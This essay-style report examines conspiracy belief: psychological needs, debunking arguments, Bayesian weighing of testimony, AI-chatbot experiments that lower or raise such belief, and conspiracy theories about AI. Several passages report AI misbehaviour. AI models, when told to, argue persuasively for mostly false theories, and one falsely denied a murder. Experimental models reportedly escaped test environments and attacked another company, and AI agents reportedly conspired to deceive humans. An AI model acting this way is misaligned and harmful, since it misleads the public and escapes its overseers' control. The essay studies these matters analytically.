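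Other evidence suggests that people find a theory more attractive when others around them believe it. Cookson (2021), in *Perceived beliefs of the in group predict conspiracy theory belief*, found that people are more likely to believe a conspiracy theory if they think members of their own group believe it. The correlation could arise because people follow their friends, because they choose friends who agree with them, or because they assume others think as they do. None of these explanations fits well with a wish to stand out from one's own group, although members of a small group can still enjoy feeling different from everyone else.

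### How much the wish to be special explains

Need for uniqueness accounts for about 1% of the differences between people in conspiracy belief, based on the CREST average. Allowing for imprecise questionnaires would raise this to about 2%. Narcissism accounts for 5% to 8%, but much of that may be due to hostility and distrust. Imhoff and Lamberty claimed only that the desire to stick out from the crowd plays a small part. The popular picture of believers as people who want to feel superior greatly exaggerates these results.

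Even this small share may not mean that the wish to feel special causes belief. Belief could also produce the wish, as an essay on the website Knowing Neurons acknowledges. A person who accepts an unpopular theory and is ridiculed for it may come to take pride in being different. The CREST synthesis cannot establish whether the wish causes belief, because it used surveys that questioned people only once. The experiments on social motives that Biddlestone and colleagues combined showed no reliable effect.

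The evidence about timing is somewhat better for collective narcissism. Agnieszka Golec de Zavala and Christopher Federico followed Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign and found that conspiracy thinking grew more among those high in collective narcissism. This makes it less likely that conspiracy belief came first. But the campaign was full of accusations about rigged elections and foreign influence, and collective narcissists may have heard more of them or been more willing to believe the politicians who made them.

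The evidence that need for uniqueness causes conspiracy belief comes mainly from the two experiments by Lantian and colleagues. Their results should be treated with caution, because a few early experiments on lost control also found an effect, and larger ones could not reproduce it. If the true effect of need for uniqueness were as small as the CREST correlation suggests, an experiment that raised it by half a standard deviation would increase conspiracy belief by only about 0.06 standard deviations. Detecting that difference reliably would take nearly 9,000 people.

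## What a psychological explanation shows about whether a belief is true

The wish to feel special explains little of the difference between believers and sceptics, and the other needs do not explain much more. If psychologists did find a need that accounted for most conspiracy belief, many people would take this as a good reason to reject the theories. Critics of those who fear an AI catastrophe sometimes reason the same way.

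Philosophers call this a debunking argument, which means an argument that a belief is unjustified because its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. Applied to a conspiracy theory, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People believe the theory because it meets a psychological need.
2. The need would lead them to believe it whether or not it was true.
3. They have no independent evidence for it.
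4. Therefore, their belief is unjustified.

Even if all three premises are correct, the theory may still be true. Suppose you see from a clock that it is ten past three, then learn that the clock stopped yesterday. This removes your reason for thinking it is ten past three without giving you any reason to think it isn't, so you need to check another clock to find out.

In *The epistemology of debunking argumentation*, Egeland (2022) argues that debunking arguments generally have a simple and valid form, so the conclusion follows if the premises are true. Whether the premises are true depends on the particular explanation of how people came to hold the belief.

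### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. As the philosopher Amia Srinivasan points out in *The Archimedean Urge*, everything we believe depends on accidents such as our birthplace and education. A woman who learned at school that the Earth orbits the Sun would probably have believed the opposite if she had been born in 1300, but this is no reason for her to doubt it now.

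In the 1940s, the writer C. S. Lewis invented the name "Bulverism" for the related habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining the error instead of refuting the claim. He named it after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father says so only because he is a man, and Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone. Lewis thought one should show that a person is mistaken before explaining why. For example, if a man claims to have a large bank balance, his friends can find out whether this is wishful thinking only by checking the figures.

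Lewis's advice works when the figures are available. But when the man's word is the only evidence, his wishful thinking matters because it affects how reliable his word is.

### How much an assertion is worth as evidence

Suppose there is a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, that officials are hiding something, and a neighbour then says that they are. If she would be equally likely to say this whether it was true or false, the odds stay at 1 to 9. If she would be twice as likely to say it if it were true as if it were false, the odds double to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%.

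A psychological need to believe something usually makes a person's assertion of it weaker evidence, but not worthless. Suppose that, without the need, 20% of people would assert a cover-up when there was one and 2% would when there wasn't. If the need leads the same share of the remaining people to assert one in both cases, the assertion is still more common when there was a cover-up, but by a smaller ratio than ten to one.

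| Share of the others who assert it because of the need | Assert it if true | Assert it if false | Odds multiplied by | New probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2% | 10 | 53% |
| 5% | 24% | 6.9% | 3.5 | 28% |
| 50% | 60% | 51% | 1.2 | 12% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |

Even a need that affects only one person in twenty makes the assertion much weaker evidence. But the probability of a cover-up never falls below the original 10%, because the need is not evidence against one. The assertion would lower that probability only if people made it more often when it was false than when it was true.

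The number of people who hold a belief matters as evidence only if they judged for themselves. If each person is twice as likely to reach a conclusion when it is true as when it is false, ten people who reach it independently multiply the odds that it is true by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. If all ten are repeating the same video, they count as one judgment and only double the odds.

### Whether a need would produce the belief anyway

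The claim that people believe conspiracy theories because of a psychological need has little support, since the correlations are small and most large experiments on loss of control found no effect. A particular believer may instead have adopted a theory after reading a convincing book.

Sceptics of conspiracy theories also have psychological needs that their beliefs can meet. People who rely on the government for their safety have a motive to think well of it, whether or not its officials are honest. If we discount beliefs because they meet such needs, we have to give little weight to either side's opinion and examine the evidence.

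The psychological need behind a belief can also depend on the facts. East Germany's secret police had well over 100,000 informers, so people there who felt watched often were. Fear may have made them more suspicious, but they would have been less afraid in a country without informers. Their suspicion was therefore partly a response to real informers, even if it came through fear.

If a need did keep a belief going regardless of the truth, evidence against the belief should have little effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some then had three rounds of conversation with OpenAI's AI model GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue against the theory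 and address the participant's own evidence. The rest talked to the model about an unrelated subject, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

The conversations lasted about eight minutes. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than among the others (d = 1.15), and in the second by 12.3 points more (d = 0.79). The effect in the first experiment had not faded when the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and two months. People who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world changed less, by about 6 points.

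These figures need some caution because in June 2026 the journal *Science*, which published the study, warned readers about its data. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that an error in merging code had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data on 2,094 people in September, and the fall in belief was still about 20%. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

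An eight-minute conversation about the evidence does not give anyone more control over their life, so the drop in belief that followed counts against the idea that a need stops believers from responding to facts. Needs may still play a part. In the first experiment, 73% of the people who discussed their theory still rated it at 50 or above afterwards. A need may also have led someone to a belief that evidence later weakened, and Costello and colleagues accept that their results do not rule this out.

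### Whether facts or sympathy changed people's minds

Participants might have changed their minds because the model was polite, because they trusted a machine, or because someone had finally listened to them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested such explanations in *Just the Facts* by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The first experiment had 1,290 participants and the second had 903.

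| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | 10.9 |
| 1 | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | Participants were told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | The AI's replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
| 1 | The AI had instructions to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
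| 2 | Standard | 14.6 |
| 2 | One message from the AI, with no conversation | 11.8 |
| 2 | Unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Only the version without facts, in which the model relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, was much less effective than the standard one. If believers mainly wanted their psychological needs met, this approach should have worked fairly well. The researchers also measured how much the model tried to build rapport, including by attending to those needs, and found no relationship with the change in belief. But the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so tone and trust may have had smaller effects that it missed.

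The reductions did not require trust in machines either. Costello and colleagues describe an experiment by Boissin and colleagues (2025) that found similar reductions when participants believed they were talking to a human expert.

Conversations with AI have also reduced beliefs that political loyalty or prejudice gives people an obvious motive to keep. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud and found that arguments tailored to their values worked no better than arguments tailored to their information. The Anti-Defamation League's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025) reported a lasting reduction in beliefs about Jewish plots. The League, which campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study.

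### Conversations in the days after a shooting

Most of these theories were old, so the AI had plenty of published evidence to use. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran similar experiments within days of the assassination attempt on Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Among 472 and 1,042 people with conspiratorial views about these events, a conversation with an AI model lowered belief by about 7 points more than a conversation about cats and dogs. It also worked better than a list of 15 facts.

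Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model argued less from evidence and more from the need for caution when information is scarce. That is reasonable, since a gap in the record is not evidence of a plot. But the researchers had told the model to argue against conspiracy theories before investigators had finished their work, so the fall in belief can't be evidence that the theories were false. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model even wrongly claimed that nobody had murdered him.

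The evidence that the conversations affected beliefs about later events was mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a Secret Service agent spotted a gunman hiding at Trump's golf course in Florida. People who had discussed the first attempt with the AI were less likely to think that the truth about the second would stay hidden. However, the conversations about Kirk had no significant effect on beliefs about a later shooting at a church in Michigan.

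### AI models that argue for conspiracy theories

If people respond to evidence, they may also respond to false claims that look like evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI model then argued for or against it. Another AI system fact-checked the theories and classed 91% of them as false.

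| AI model | Rise in belief when told to argue for the theory | Fall when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

When the models were not told to be accurate, they raised belief in conspiracy theories about as easily as they lowered it. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than those against them. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories even when the researchers told it to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points.

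Instructing the AI to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by about two thirds. Some of the rise remained because a model can mislead people with true facts by leaving out context. When the AI later corrected its false claims, belief fell below its original level.

These results change what the earlier experiments show about the debunking argument. Believers respond to what looks like good evidence, but they often can't tell whether it is good. If a man believes in a plot only because of documents a chatbot invented, that explanation undermines his belief far more directly than a general theory about his need for control does, because the chatbot would have invented the documents whether or not the plot was real.

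People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the experiment with the newer models, the share of participants who said they would post in support of their theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for it, the share rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these rises was statistically significant. A public post may therefore be slightly better evidence than a private belief, although the experiment measured only intentions to post.

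### Whether conspiracy theories deserve suspicion as a class

The remaining premise of the debunking argument is that believers have no independent evidence. The obvious test is to examine their evidence, but no one has time to do that for every theory. Philosophers disagree about whether one may reject a conspiracy theory without examining the evidence for it.

Dentith and Tsapos explain that Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor named the two sides in 2010. Generalists think we can assess whether conspiracy theories are rational without looking at particular ones. Particularists deny this and judge each theory on its evidence. Popper's argument that plots rarely succeed, and Pigden's reply to it, are part of the same dispute.

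Quassim Cassam is a prominent critic of particularism, though Boudry and Napolitano (2023) note that he has not adopted the label "generalist". According to Dentith, Cassam is less interested in the evidence for conspiracy theories than in the gullibility of the people who believe them. This approach is close to a debunking argument, but it explains belief by a fault of character instead of a psychological need. It has the same weakness, because a gullible person can believe something true.

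David Coady, a particularist, compares the phrase "conspiracy theory" with the medieval word "heresy", since people can use either to discredit an opinion merely because it contradicts an official one. Dentith points to plots that later proved real, such as the American Atomic Energy Commission's efforts to hide the harm from radioactive fallout in the 1950s. People who dismiss accusations of such plots because they are called conspiracy theories make it easier for officials to get away with plotting.

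Part of the disagreement is about words. Boudry and Napolitano observe that generalism is obviously false if a conspiracy theory is any theory about a secret plot, because everyone knows that some plots are real. But if the phrase means an unfounded theory about a plot, generalism is true by definition. In *Genuine Generalism*, Thorpe and Kallestrup likewise argue that each side is right given what it means by the term, though they think a real disagreement can be recovered. Watergate was a conspiracy theory under the five-part definition, so nobody using that definition can reject all conspiracy theories as false.

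In 1999, Brian Keeley offered a narrower reason for suspicion of conspiracy theories. Some survive for years although investigators find nothing to support them, and believers have to add more people to the plot to explain the lack of evidence. His main example was the theory that federal agents were involved in the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. If the police, the courts and the press all fail to confirm such a theory, a believer may conclude that they are hiding the truth too. Eventually the believer distrusts nearly every source of information about public events and has little left on which to base any belief, including belief in the plot.

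If an honest investigation would miss a real plot 30% of the time, then three independent investigations that find nothing multiply the odds of a plot by 0.3³, or 0.027, making them about 37 times lower. A believer can avoid this result only by extending the distrust to the investigators and supposing that they were dishonest or not really independent.

The institutions that support an official account are sometimes not independent. In the Moscow show trials of the 1930s, Stalin's government decided the verdicts in advance, so the agreement of police, judges and newspapers added no evidence beyond the government's own claims. Dentith adds that evidence may be lacking because the plotters have hidden it well, and that people can judge a theory stale too soon. Keeley, for example, was writing only four years after the Oklahoma City bombing. Dentith therefore allows a weak suspicion of such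 theories. That suspicion is a good enough reason to spend one's time on something else, but it does not show that the theories are false.

Several philosophers have looked for a middle position. Noordhof (2025), in *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories*, identifies four features that count against any conspiracy theory that has them. Dentith (2026) argues that weaker forms of generalism cannot justify the dismissive attitude generalists recommend.

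Both sides are partly right if the record of similar theories sets only the starting odds. Suppose one in a hundred theories of a certain kind is true, or odds of 1 to 99. Three independent pieces of evidence, each ten times more likely if the plot is real than if it isn't, raise the odds to 1,000 to 99, or a probability of 91%. A reporter who heard in June 1972 that the president's staff were behind a burglary could reasonably have doubted it. By August, the *Washington Post* had reported that a $25,000 cheque meant for Nixon's campaign had gone into a burglar's bank account.

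## Conspiracy theories about AI

In RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (June 2023), the behavioural scientist Douglas Yeung predicted that AI would attract conspiracy theories, as the moon landing and 5G mobile networks had. He gave two main reasons. AI systems cannot explain how they reach their answers, so people may make up their own explanations. And the organisations that develop and use AI are mostly large technology companies and governments, which many people already distrust.

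By late 2026 there were several such theories, and they accuse very different plotters.

| Supposed plotter | Example | Supposed hidden aim |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | AI deliberately gathers information about people | To control humanity |
| Companies or states that use AI | Companies develop AI in order to eliminate jobs | To make citizens depend on payments from the state |
| People who warn about AI | Companies stage incidents in which their models "go rogue" | To justify controlling the public |

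The first example comes from a questionnaire in *Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025), and the "AI takeover" that some people expected during the outages of November 2026 is a similar idea. An AI can be a plotter under the five-part definition only if several systems, or a system and some humans, secretly work together towards a harmful aim. This is now plausible on a small scale. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes a series of hacks in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, showed that they can conspire to deceive humans. These particular hacks are not evidence that AI in general is already collecting information in order to control everyone.

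The second example comes from *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip* (The Skeptic, 2026) by Benjamin Dow, a management professor who studies belief in conspiracy theories. Dow thinks it is reasonable to suspect AI companies of withholding information or acting selfishly. The theory about state payments goes much further, because it treats a plot against workers as the only reason for developing AI. A company can profit from software that does a job more cheaply, whatever happens to the people who used to do it. Such a company is more like Popper's house buyer, who raises prices without wanting to, than like a plotter.

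### The claim that "rogue AI" reports were staged

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that experimental models had left their test environments and reached the wider internet without the companies' knowledge, according to The Irish Times' *AI apes fiction as OpenAI and Anthropic models go rogue* (2026). Some people concluded that the reports were part of a plot. An example is Health Impact News' *Are you ready for the rogue AI psy-op?* (5 August 2026). A "psy-op", or psychological operation, is an attempt to manipulate the public.

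The first proposed motive is commercial. On this account, a company that "admits" its model is smarter than it realised gets free advertising, as if Ford had admitted that its cars used less fuel than planned. Rival companies then have to report incidents too, or their models will seem less clever.

The author then makes a different accusation, that someone is steering the public towards fear of AI. The author's "soft prediction" is that a "false flag", here a staged disaster blamed on AI, would cause deaths or huge financial losses before the end of 2026. The rules that followed would have "everything to do with controlling you" and nothing to do with controlling AI.

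The comparison with Ford leaves out the companies' admission of poor control. A car that drove itself out of the factory at night would be impressive, but many customers would hesitate to buy one. An escaped model is likewise evidence of both ability and poor control, so reporting it may hurt a company as much as it helps.

The predicted accident would be little evidence of a plot, because if AI is dangerous, a serious accident is likely sooner or later even if nobody is plotting. A believer who had read the prediction could still take a real accident as proof.

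Staging the incidents would also have required rivals, and perhaps a victim, to cooperate. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's models attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. Either Hugging Face took part in the plot or OpenAI really attacked it, in which case the harm was real even if the stated cause was false.

The absence of a confession is weak evidence against the plot. By Grimes's formula, a plot with 200 members would have less than a 2% chance of exposure within four months, even at the highest of his three leak rates. Former employees' statements are more informative. Jacob Coxon, who had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused them of gambling with people's lives. Coxon also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone. A junior researcher might not have known about a secret operation, but one would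 expect a disillusioned employee who had seen colleagues faking the danger to say the opposite.

Other writers have suggested a plot without asserting one. In *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, published in the conservative magazine The New American, Dragu (2026) asked whether warnings about AI were "an excuse for global control". Such a question invites readers to suspect a plot without the writer having to show that there is one.

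### President Trump's "SICK conspiracy"

Dragu's article appeared on 14 September 2026, the same day President Donald Trump made the best-known accusation against people who warn about AI. Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for slower development of AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the idea, and Elon Musk also wanted more government oversight. On Sunday 13 September, during a visit to Ireland, Trump said that people who wanted to slow AI down were a negative force.

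Trump made the accusation in a series of posts on his social network, Truth Social, that Monday. He wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a "HOAX". Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, reports that Trump compared these fears with the Russia investigation and his own two impeachments. ABC News quotes another post: "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". Trump added that only China was happy about it.

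The posts imply several powerful actors and a harmful aim, as the definition requires, but they fit the secrecy requirement less well because the calls for oversight were public. If there was a secret, it must have concerned motives, for example that the executives knew their warnings were false. Dow notes that Trump offered no evidence of a plot. Dow also takes him to mean that there was a hidden effort to help China, which goes slightly beyond the quoted words. China could welcome restrictions on American AI without having arranged them.

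Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but if the regulation really would ruin them, their support for it is a reason to think they are sincere, because people rarely invent a danger to destroy their own businesses. Trump's other posts also imply that AI poses some danger, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

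Industry leaders sometimes ask for regulation when they expect to survive it better than their competitors. The cigarette maker Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco, and its rivals complained that the rules would protect its lead in the market. An AI company could have a similar motive. The content of a proposed rule, and which companies could afford to obey it, would be better evidence of such a motive than the request itself.

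### Whether talk of doom serves the companies

Many critics think warnings of catastrophe help AI companies, but most do not allege a plot. One example is *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), also published on 14 September. Lennard argues that whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with harms that AI is already causing. The warnings came as Americans were organising against data centres and some schools were banning AI. Lennard adds that the same people are likely to profit from investment in both AI and AI safety.

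This argument is about incentives and attention, and it doesn't depend on a secret. *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay by Ball, is more ambiguous. Ball says the AI industry imposed the extinction story on the public by exploiting old tales about intelligent machines and cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. Ball writes that the public was "groomed", which suggests deliberate deception. But Ball also thinks the companies have been so successful that they now seem to believe the myth themselves, and if they do, they aren't lying when they repeat it.

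The table separates four claims that are easy to confuse.

| Claim | Requires secret coordination? | Requires lying? |
|---|---|---|
| Talk of extinction is convenient for AI companies | No | No |
| The industry spread a myth and came to believe it | No, a shared interest is enough | Perhaps at first |
| Companies exaggerate incidents to advertise their models | No, each could do it alone | Yes, or at least carelessness with the truth |
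| Companies stage incidents so that governments can control the public | Yes | Yes |

Only the last claim is clearly a conspiracy theory, and evidence for any of the others does little to support it. If a company's share price rose after every frightening report, the company would have an incentive to frighten people, but that would not show that it had agreed with its rivals to invent the incidents.

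The incentives are mixed. Lennard acknowledges that AI shares had fallen in the days around the September warnings, which would be surprising if investors treated the warnings as advertising. A brief fall does not rule out a longer-term benefit, such as a reputation for having the most powerful product. Altman described slower development as a worthwhile sacrifice, although a chief executive with something to gain could say the same.

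The companies' interests also can't explain the whole history of the idea. Ball mentions that the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of the danger in a 2014 book. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak about it more freely. Commercial motives could explain why executives repeat the warning and why newspapers hear it from them so often, but they don't explain well why someone would give up a job to make it. Ball would reply that people inside the industry share its picture of technology even if they earn nothing from the warning. That may be true, but it concerns how they frame the subject, and calling it a deception would be misleading.

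If an executive benefits from making a frightening claim, the executive's word is weaker evidence for it, but the benefit is not evidence that the claim is false. The same applies to a person's psychological need to believe it. Lennard's argument could hold even if the danger is real, since a real future danger could also distract people from present harms. Researchers could test this by checking whether people who read about extinction become less concerned about data centres, surveillance or job losses.

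### What makes people suspect an AI

Zhao and colleagues ran four studies with 1,897 people to find out which qualities of an AI are linked to conspiracy belief. They focused on autonomy, which is how far a system can work without human instructions or interference, and interdependence, which they define as how far the system's interests match those of its users.

In the first study, 300 Americans described their impression of AI in general and rated ten statements about plots on a seven-point scale. People who thought AI was more autonomous believed in the plots more (r = .32), and people who thought its interests matched those of humans believed in them less (−.19). Belief in the plots was not clearly related to how intelligent people thought AI was (.09) or how easy they thought its decisions were to understand (.00). The last result counts against Yeung's prediction that people would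 invent plots to fill the gaps in their understanding, although it comes from a single survey.

Five of the ten statements were accusations against humans who use AI, and five were accusations against AI itself. People who agreed with one set usually agreed with the other (r = .78), so the researchers combined them into a single score. That score is reliable, but it doesn't separate the two kinds of belief. Somebody may know that governments use AI for surveillance and still think it absurd that AI has plans of its own.

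The other three studies were experiments. Participants read about an invented AI that either did or did not need instructions or information from its users. The description also presented the AI as serving either the users' interests or those of the company behind it. Participants then rated statements about plots involving that AI. The table gives average belief on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Study | Invented AI | Participants | Less autonomous | More autonomous | Serves users | Serves the company |
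|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Shopping assistant | 400 Americans | 2.83 | 3.74 | 2.97 | 3.61 |
| 3 | Banking chatbot | 400 Americans | 2.59 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| 4 | Shopping assistant | 400 Americans, 397 Chinese | 2.73 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 3.45 |

All six differences are statistically significant and range from 0.33 to 0.59 standard deviations, larger than the effects in most experiments on conspiracy belief. The averages all stayed below the midpoint of 4, so a typical participant still rejected the plots after reading about a more independent or less friendly AI, but less firmly.

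Part of this may be sensible reasoning. One statement was that governments or corporations use the shopping assistant to collect personal information in order to control society. Someone who has just read that the assistant puts its developers' interests first has learned something relevant to whether it misuses personal data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions of autonomy also raised the subject of privacy. The experiments therefore show that people respond to these two qualities, but not that the response is irrational. Testing belief in plots that have nothing to do with data, such as rigged elections in another country, would help separate a reasonable inference from a general rise in suspicion.

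### How much of the effect depends on threat

Zhao and colleagues proposed that autonomous and unfriendly AI makes people fear for society, and that this fear leads them to suspect a plot. This is the same idea as in van Prooijen's existential threat model. The evidence varied between studies. In the second study, the sense of threat statistically accounted for part of the effect of autonomy, but not reliably for that of interdependence. In the third, it accounted for part of the effect of interdependence, but not reliably for that of autonomy. In the fourth, it accounted for part of both effects.

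The researchers then combined all their data. The published results seem to have the two labels reversed. They show autonomy reducing the sense of threat and interdependence increasing it, but every study found the opposite. If the labels are swapped, the figures match the separate studies well.

| Quality of the AI | Effect through threat | Remaining effect | Share through threat |
|---|---|---|---|
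| More autonomy | .084 | .156 | 35% |
| More interdependence | −.120 | −.082 | 59% |

Threat therefore seems to account for most of the effect of interdependence but only about a third of the effect of autonomy. Even these shares may be too high, because the researchers measured the sense of threat but did not vary it separately, and believing in a plot can itself make people feel threatened.

The first study also tested whether people suspected AI because it made them feel they had lost control. Feeling less control over life because of AI was closely related to conspiracy belief (.54). But when the researchers considered several feelings together, loss of control accounted for only a small part of the link with autonomy (p = .049) and no detectable part of the link with interdependence. This gives little support to Dow's suggestion that AI attracts conspiracy theories partly because people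 need to feel secure and in control.

American participants believed in the plots more than Chinese participants did, and their greater concern about privacy statistically accounted for some of the difference. Describing the AI as serving its users or not had a much larger effect on these beliefs in China (d of about 0.8) than in the United States (about 0.2). The description also changed Chinese participants' impressions of the AI more, so they may have been more willing to believe it. Americans who assume that every shopping app serves its owner would not be reassured by a sentence that says otherwise.

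Zhao's later research found that people who believe more in conspiracy theories are also more likely to attribute intentions and feelings to AI (summarised in VU Amsterdam's *A sense of threat fuels belief in conspiracy theories*, 2026). This resembles the earlier findings about anthropomorphism. But AI is a harder case than a mountain or a television set, because an AI agent does pursue goals in some sense, and saying that it has intentions may be the most practical way to describe it.

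### A questionnaire that counts fears as conspiracy beliefs

A different group of researchers has published a questionnaire specifically for this subject, the Artificial Intelligence Conspiracy Beliefs Scale. In *Dark Future*, Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025) tested it on 788 people in Turkey, with an average age of 25, recruited through internet forums and social media. Participants rated 30 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), in five groups: global control, disinformation, human labour and intelligence, arms rivalry and world peace, and personal relationships.

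Three of those five headings cover harms that could happen without any plot. Companies and states could cause job losses, an arms race or lonelier lives by openly pursuing their own interests. The statements researchers have quoted from this scale and from Zhao and colleagues' questionnaire vary in how well they describe a conspiracy.

| Statement | Source | Secret plot or feared outcome? |
|---|---|---|
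| AI will surpass human intelligence and become capable of ruling humans | Lin and colleagues | Feared outcome, with no plotter, secret or motive |
| Only a handful of humans will be behind a world order that AI controls | Lin and colleagues | Concentrated power, without stated secrecy or harmful intent |
| Governments and corporations use AI to monitor people constantly, against their privacy rights | Zhao and colleagues | Powerful actors and harm, but no secrecy, and partly true in some countries |
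| AI deliberately collects information in order to control humanity | Zhao and colleagues | A harmful hidden aim, though AI is the only actor |

The first statement is a forecast about technology, and was an example from the original pool of 49 statements, from which Lin and colleagues later removed 19. According to *Dark Future*, an earlier version of the second statement added that the handful of people would direct humanity in line with their own interests. The revised wording dropped this motive, so a person could agree with the statement without believing in a plot, because a few companies own most of the best AI systems.

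Lin and colleagues define conspiracy theories as usually involving a secret and harmful plan. They also write that worries about AI taking jobs, being used as a weapon by dangerous people or destroying the human species "have turned into conspiracy theories". But people can fear extinction without believing in a secret plan, and many who fear it expect an accident.

The results are consistent with the scale largely measuring worry. Scores correlated at .65, .62 and .56 with three kinds of anxiety about AI, and at .51 with a general questionnaire about conspiracy theories. The strongest correlation was with anxiety about losing jobs to AI, a subject the scale itself covers. Lin and colleagues treat this as evidence that the scale is valid, but the correlations could equally mean that two questionnaires measured the same worry.

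Scores were also unusually high, averaging about 3.7 on a scale with a midpoint of 3, and about 4.0 for arms rivalry and for personal relationships. People with postgraduate education scored higher than those who had finished only high school (3.75 against 3.51), whereas in most research more educated people believe less in conspiracy theories. This could be because educated people have read more about the risks of AI, although an online sample of young Turks may be unusual in other ways.

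An invented respondent shows how the mixture could mislead. Suppose the 17 statements about labour, arms and relationships describe only outcomes, as their headings suggest. A woman strongly agrees with all of them, strongly rejects all eight about global control, and is neutral on the five about disinformation. Her average is

(17 × 5 + 8 × 1 + 5 × 3) / 30 = 3.6

This is almost the same as the average participant's score, although she rejects every suggestion of a plot for global control. If she also agreed with the statements about disinformation, because she has seen many fake videos, her score would be 3.8 or higher.

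The correlation of .51 with general conspiracy belief shows that the scale measures more than worry. Some of that correlation probably comes from statements that describe plots, and some from a tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire presents. To separate fear from suspicion, researchers could write two statements about each outcome, one predicting it and one describing a plot to cause it. For example, one statement might be that AI will eliminate many jobs, and the other that companies are secretly using AI to make people poor and obedient. People who accept the first but reject the second are worried without holding a conspiracy belief.

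The distinction matters in practice because Lin and colleagues suggest that government personnel could use the scale to identify people inclined towards conspiracy theories and to design programmes that stop the theories from spreading. A scale with statements like the forecast about superhuman AI would also identify people who had read the AI companies' own warnings and believed them.

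## Whether fear of an AI catastrophe is a conspiracy belief

Lin and colleagues may have accidentally counted some worries about AI as conspiracy beliefs, but other writers deliberately compare the two. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) applies the term "conspiracy theory" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people at most kinds of mental work.

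An AI catastrophe is an event in which advanced AI causes human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Someone can fear this without believing in any plot, so the fear is not a conspiracy belief under the five-part definition. But people might still be drawn to it for similar psychological reasons, or resist evidence against it in similar ways.

### The usual argument for the danger

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski summarised the argument in order to "vaccinate" his audience against it, in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he published on his website, Idle Words. His version, based on Nick Bostrom's book, runs roughly as follows:

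1. Brains are ordinary matter, so a machine could in principle think as well as a person.
2. No law of physics stops intelligence at the human level, and electronic hardware works much faster than brains do.
3. Whatever its goals, an intelligent machine would find it useful to improve itself, and could soon become far more capable than its makers.
4. A very intelligent machine can have any goal, including a trivial one.
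5. Unless its makers gave it values like ours, it would pursue its goal at our expense.

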